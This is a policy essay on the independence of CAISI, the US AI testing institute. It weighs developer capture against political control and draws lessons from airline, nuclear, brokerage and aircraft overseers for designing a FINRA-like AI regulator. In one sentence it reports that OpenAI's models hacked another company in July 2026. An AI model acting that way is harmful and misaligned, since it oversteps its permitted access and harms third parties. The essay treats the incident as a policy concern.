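The public evidence from 2026 suggests that political control is now a greater threat to CAISI's independence than pressure from developers. Officials reportedly removed its director, stopped its publications and gave important testing work to other agencies. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* adds that the White House didn't name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software flaws. There is no comparable list of times a developer forced CAISI to change course.

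That comparison is somewhat unfair, because political interference, such as a dismissal, is more likely to be reported than an evaluator's decision not to ask a question. The British request for weights became public only because officials later talked to a journalist.

Political control can also help particular companies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade Trump to hold back an order with a 90-day review period, then dropped his opposition when the period became 30 days. The Brennan Center also notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions, and that companies can appeal to him directly. A company that has the president's attention doesn't need to capture the testers if the White House can overrule them.

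This gives developers another reason to want CAISI authorized by law. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for up to 18 days under rules it couldn't read beforehand, and the same could happen to any competitor. A company might prefer stricter tests with published standards and a right of appeal. But authorization alone wouldn't prevent what happened in 2026. The law would also have to specify who can dismiss the director and when the institute must publish its results.

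### Signs that fit several explanations

Many of the facts that critics cite would look the same whether the cause was capture, a shortage of money or political control.

| Observation | If companies had captured the institute | If it lacked money | If politicians controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few published results on American models | Companies want bad results kept private | Staff have no time to write reports | Officials order silence |
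| No known delay to a release | Evaluators don't want to upset developers | Tests are too shallow to find the worst flaws | Officials want fast releases, or make the decision elsewhere |
| Critical reports on Chinese models | The reports help American companies' sales | Downloadable models are the easiest to test | The reports serve the rivalry with China |
| Frequent changes of leadership | Directors leave for jobs at developers | Better-paid jobs are easy to find | The White House removes people it distrusts |
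| Narrow tests | Developers limit what evaluators see | The institute can't afford experts or computing | Officials choose the subjects |

The UK institute has far more money than CAISI, and there are no reports that ministers have removed its leaders or ordered it to stop publishing. Yet it also withholds many results and gave up its request for model weights, so lack of money and political interference don't explain its restraint very well. Security concerns explain part of it, and dependence on the companies' cooperation probably explains much of the rest.

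The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, came to a similar view in July 2026. It praised the UK institute's technical work but wanted a British regulator with the power to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law. Compulsory access would make an institute depend less on the companies' goodwill, but in Washington it would give more power to whoever controls the institute.

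## What happened when other industries backed their own overseers

CAISI is three years old, too young to show how an overseer that companies support will behave over decades. Airlines, nuclear utilities, stockbrokers and aircraft makers have much longer histories with overseers that protected them, took their money or used their staff. Some of these arrangements worked well, and the others failed in different ways.

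### The board that admitted no new airlines

Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938, when 16 trunk airlines flew the country's major routes. The board decided how many airlines could fly between two cities, and an airline needed the board's permission to change a fare or abandon a route. FindLaw (1998) attributes this system to a belief that the young industry needed protection and subsidies as well as regulation.

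Air travel grew more than 240-fold over the next four decades, but the board never gave a newcomer a trunk certificate. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, 79 airlines had applied for one since 1950. By 1974 only 11 trunk airlines were left.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimated what this cost passengers. A few airlines flew only within California or Texas, where the board had no authority, and they often charged less. Building on work by the economist Theodore Keeler, GAO recalculated the trunk airlines' costs as if they had filled more seats and used their aircraft more efficiently. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* puts actual fares from 1969 to 1974 at 22 to 52 percent above the estimated ones, depending on the year. At the estimated fares, passengers would have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year, though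 with more crowded planes and, on some routes, fewer flights.

The higher fares don't seem to have made flying safer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for safety, and studies found that economic regulation had little effect on it. A separate report, GAO (1977), found that the board's subsidies did more to keep airlines in business than to serve small towns.

Erickson, writing in The Alpena News, uses the board as his first example of regulatory capture. The result looks like entry-barrier capture, but the refusals alone don't prove that airlines' influence caused them, because Congress had told the board to foster "sound economic conditions" in the industry. By 1977 the board itself had concluded that its form of regulation no longer served the public, which one would not expect from a fully captured agency. Congress deregulated the airlines the next year.

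The case is a warning about licensing more than about testing. The board could refuse an airline because a route already had enough competition. This suggests that a licensing law for AI would leave an agency less room to protect incumbents if it let the agency consider only whether a model was safe.

### Nuclear utilities that inspected each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. Two months after the commission made its recommendations, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

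Nuclear plant owners had a strong financial reason to back their own overseer. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, had in effect made the plants insure each other, and that the accident made their owners realize it. A careless utility could therefore cost a careful one a lot of money. An accident anywhere could also turn the public against every plant.

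A US national commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes how the inspections worked at the time:

1. About 20 people examined each site every two years. Some were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but no one on loan for a single inspection could come from the utility under review.
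2. The inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant.
3. INPO gave the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant a shutdown.
4. Once a year, INPO's president revealed every grade to the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room. Anyone with a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
5. The utilities' mutual insurer could look at the grades, and it charged the best plants lower premiums.

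In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a $99 million budget, which the utilities funded. It paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as the operators they inspected.

INPO has no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses the plants and can close them. The two worked together against the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors had found workers asleep on the job. After the NRC ordered a shutdown, the owner submitted a plan to restart the plant. A panel convened by INPO criticized the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

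The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO with part of a large improvement in safety, including fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold reduction in a measure of radiation accidents since the 1980s. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, reached a similarly favorable view after more than a hundred interviews. But the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that INPO and the NRC inspected some plants too leniently, and questioned whether a body can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Even Ellis, then the head of INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

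An industry body can also weaken the public agency that regulates the same industry. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. One purpose of those inspections had been to check INPO's performance. Over two years the NRC also decided not to issue about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the utilities. INPO's warnings were confidential, so the public never saw them.

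The partnership has lasted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 report on nuclear safety, *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, lists INPO as a joint author.

### Private rules with and without a regulator

Stockbrokers must join and fund FINRA, the model for Google's proposed AI regulator. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that FINRA's rules have the force of law and that its board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. The SEC can change or delete the rules, and a firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

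According to the Cato Institute, experience with FINRA's predecessor and other self-regulators exposed gaps in Congress's original approach, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more control over the self-regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions.

Brokers have an obvious reason to accept the arrangement, since without it the SEC would probably write all the rules itself. It is less clear whether the arrangement protects investors well, as Better Markets' criticism suggests.

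Voluntary schemes with no regulator ready to step in have done worse. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Banks such as Bear Stearns failed to prepare for a sharp fall in house prices, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the program, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

Electric utilities are an even closer match for what critics of the AI industry fear. They opposed regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from power stations, and followed a voluntary industry plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Oil Spill Commission, which describes both cases, concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but can't replace it.

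The coal-ash plan resembles corrosive capture, but political opposition had already blocked federal and state rules, so the plan may have filled a regulatory gap more than it created one. It is also unclear whether CAISI fills a gap or creates one.

### Boeing employees who acted for the government

The FAA must certify every new type of American airliner. It has delegated some of this work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years, because it has limited staff and the manufacturers know their own aircraft best. Industry groups wanted it to delegate more. In 2005 the FAA created a system that let companies choose and manage the employees who acted on its behalf.

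Two crashes of Boeing's new 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the aircraft to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before certification, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents for MCAS, new flight-control software that played a major part in both crashes.

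About 45 FAA employees oversaw some 1,500 Boeing representatives, or one for every 33. Boeing paid the representatives, and its managers controlled much of their contact with the FAA. In Boeing's own survey, 39 percent of them reported "undue pressure". Several raised safety problems inside the company but didn't report them to the FAA.

The committee called this regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, but an international panel of aviation authorities also found that the FAA had delegated too much and had too few experienced engineers. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor, so a larger staff alone might not have solved the problem.

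Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. Four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, yet US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation could apparently work for years, which made it easy for Boeing and the FAA to become complacent.

### Testing the conditions against frontier AI

| Arrangement | Who paid | Who could overrule it | Result |
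|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Taxpayers | Congress, by changing the law | No new trunk airline in 40 years; high fares |
| INPO | Utilities | The NRC could act independently | Much safer plants, partly because of INPO |
| FINRA | Brokers | The SEC and the courts | Disputed |
| Boeing's representatives | Boeing | The FAA | The FAA missed a fatal design flaw |
| Coal-ash plan | Utilities | Federal and state regulators, which held back | A billion-gallon spill |

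The NRC, a public agency, had the power to close a plant that ignored INPO. Nobody has a comparable routine power over AI models. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it did so without published standards that a testing body could apply. The Boeing case shows that an agency needs enough experts as well as power. CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 people, roughly as many as the FAA had overseeing Boeing alone.

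An accident at one AI developer does some harm to the others. After OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, members of Congress proposed a shutdown power that would affect OpenAI's competitors too. But rivals can also win customers when a developer gets into trouble, and no insurance pool makes developers pay for each other's mistakes.

If five developers agreed to split the cost of any accident equally, a $1 billion accident would cost each of them $200 million, so each would want to inspect the others. But the developer that caused the accident would pay $200 million instead of $1 billion, and might become less careful. Charging the worst-rated developers higher premiums would help correct this, as the nuclear insurer does for damage to the utilities' own plants. A liability shield like the one OpenAI supported in Illinois would instead have reduced the losses that give companies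 a reason to watch each other.

An overseer's source of funding seems to matter less than critics often assume. Taxpayers funded the Civil Aeronautics Board, yet it protected the airlines, while the utilities funded INPO. Drug companies also pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration, but the AI Now Institute attributes that agency's strength to its ability to keep a drug off the market. The greater danger is that a company can stop paying or choose a more lenient inspector. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance, but an AI developer can leave its agreement with CAISI and still sell its models.

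INPO shows that a good overseer doesn't have to publish everything. Its officials told GAO that utilities would be less candid if the public could read the evaluations. But other utilities and an insurer saw INPO's grades, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems. CAISI's unpublished results go to the developer and other officials, but not to an insurer that could raise the developer's premiums or a hospital that could refuse to buy the model. If CAISI can't publish a result, it could still show it to someone with the power to act on it.

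An organization like INPO would also be harder to set up in AI than it was in nuclear power. The Oil Spill Commission noted that nuclear plants use a small number of known designs at fixed sites, whereas oil companies keep moving to new places and technologies and worry about revealing trade secrets. AI is more like oil in these respects. Most utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so an inspector from another utility usually didn't work for a competitor, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would.

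Developers do have an organization to build on. An earlier Lawfare article by Thomas noted that every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to the same industry body. Nuclear utilities were also fragmented before Three Mile Island, so AI companies' current lack of cohesion doesn't mean they could never cooperate in this way.

### How to design a FINRA for AI

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It followed Silicon Valley's complaints about the government's improvised restrictions on new models.

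Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that such a body could work but argue that its design will decide whether anyone trusts it (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

Their main proposal is to separate three jobs. People with no industry funding would define what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing tools but have no say in what counts as a pass. Independent institutions would then evaluate the models, perhaps combining the security expertise of the research organization RAND with the civil rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

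They also want multi-year agreements that tie companies' money to access, including access to models used only internally. This would address a weakness of CAISI, which is that developers can withdraw. Evaluators would need stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that they didn't treat the job as a step towards working for a developer.

AI testing creates a problem FINRA has never had, because the results themselves can be dangerous to reveal. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance which results to publish, which to give only to the developer and which to classify. They warn that officials would otherwise gradually classify more and more. They also propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and funding tests for problems such as privacy violations.

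Because the science of testing is immature, they would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of relying on a single test of one model. This makes sense for systems that change often, but like Google's proposed audits, it could miss a dangerous flaw. Companies would eventually need to take part to sell models in the United States, but the article gives little detail on who could stop a release or punish a company after a bad result.

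Thomas pays more attention to enforcement. A government supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry body didn't respond adequately. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, and the supervisor could suspend them afterwards. Companies that sell computing power would fund the industry body so that it didn't depend on any one developer. The supervisor, not the industry body, would decide which companies had to join, because incumbents could otherwise set the membership criteria to suit themselves.

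The two plans differ most in how they would keep the body independent. Thomas relies heavily on a board with more independent members than industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues think board composition alone has never been enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too. I find their separation of jobs more convincing, but it would work best if backed by Thomas's supervisor.

A legal objection could defeat either version. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. One constitutional concern is that Congress can't hand lawmaking to a private body. Thomas would address it by requiring the government to approve every rule, but the courts would have to decide whether that was enough.

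### The problem with famous cases

People tend to study overseers that failed disastrously or succeeded surprisingly. Suppose 100 industries set up bodies like INPO and 90 of those bodies achieved nothing. If historians wrote only about the other ten, every known case would be a success. Accident investigations have the opposite bias. The House committee examined delegation only at Boeing, so its report can't show whether other manufacturers avoided the same problems or were luckier.

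The timing also differed. Nuclear utilities created INPO after an accident had frightened all of them, when a regulator could already close their plants. AI companies asked for an institute before Congress had given any agency comparable power over their models. None of these other industries made quite the same request as the AI companies did in 2024, for a public body that could test their products but couldn't forbid them.
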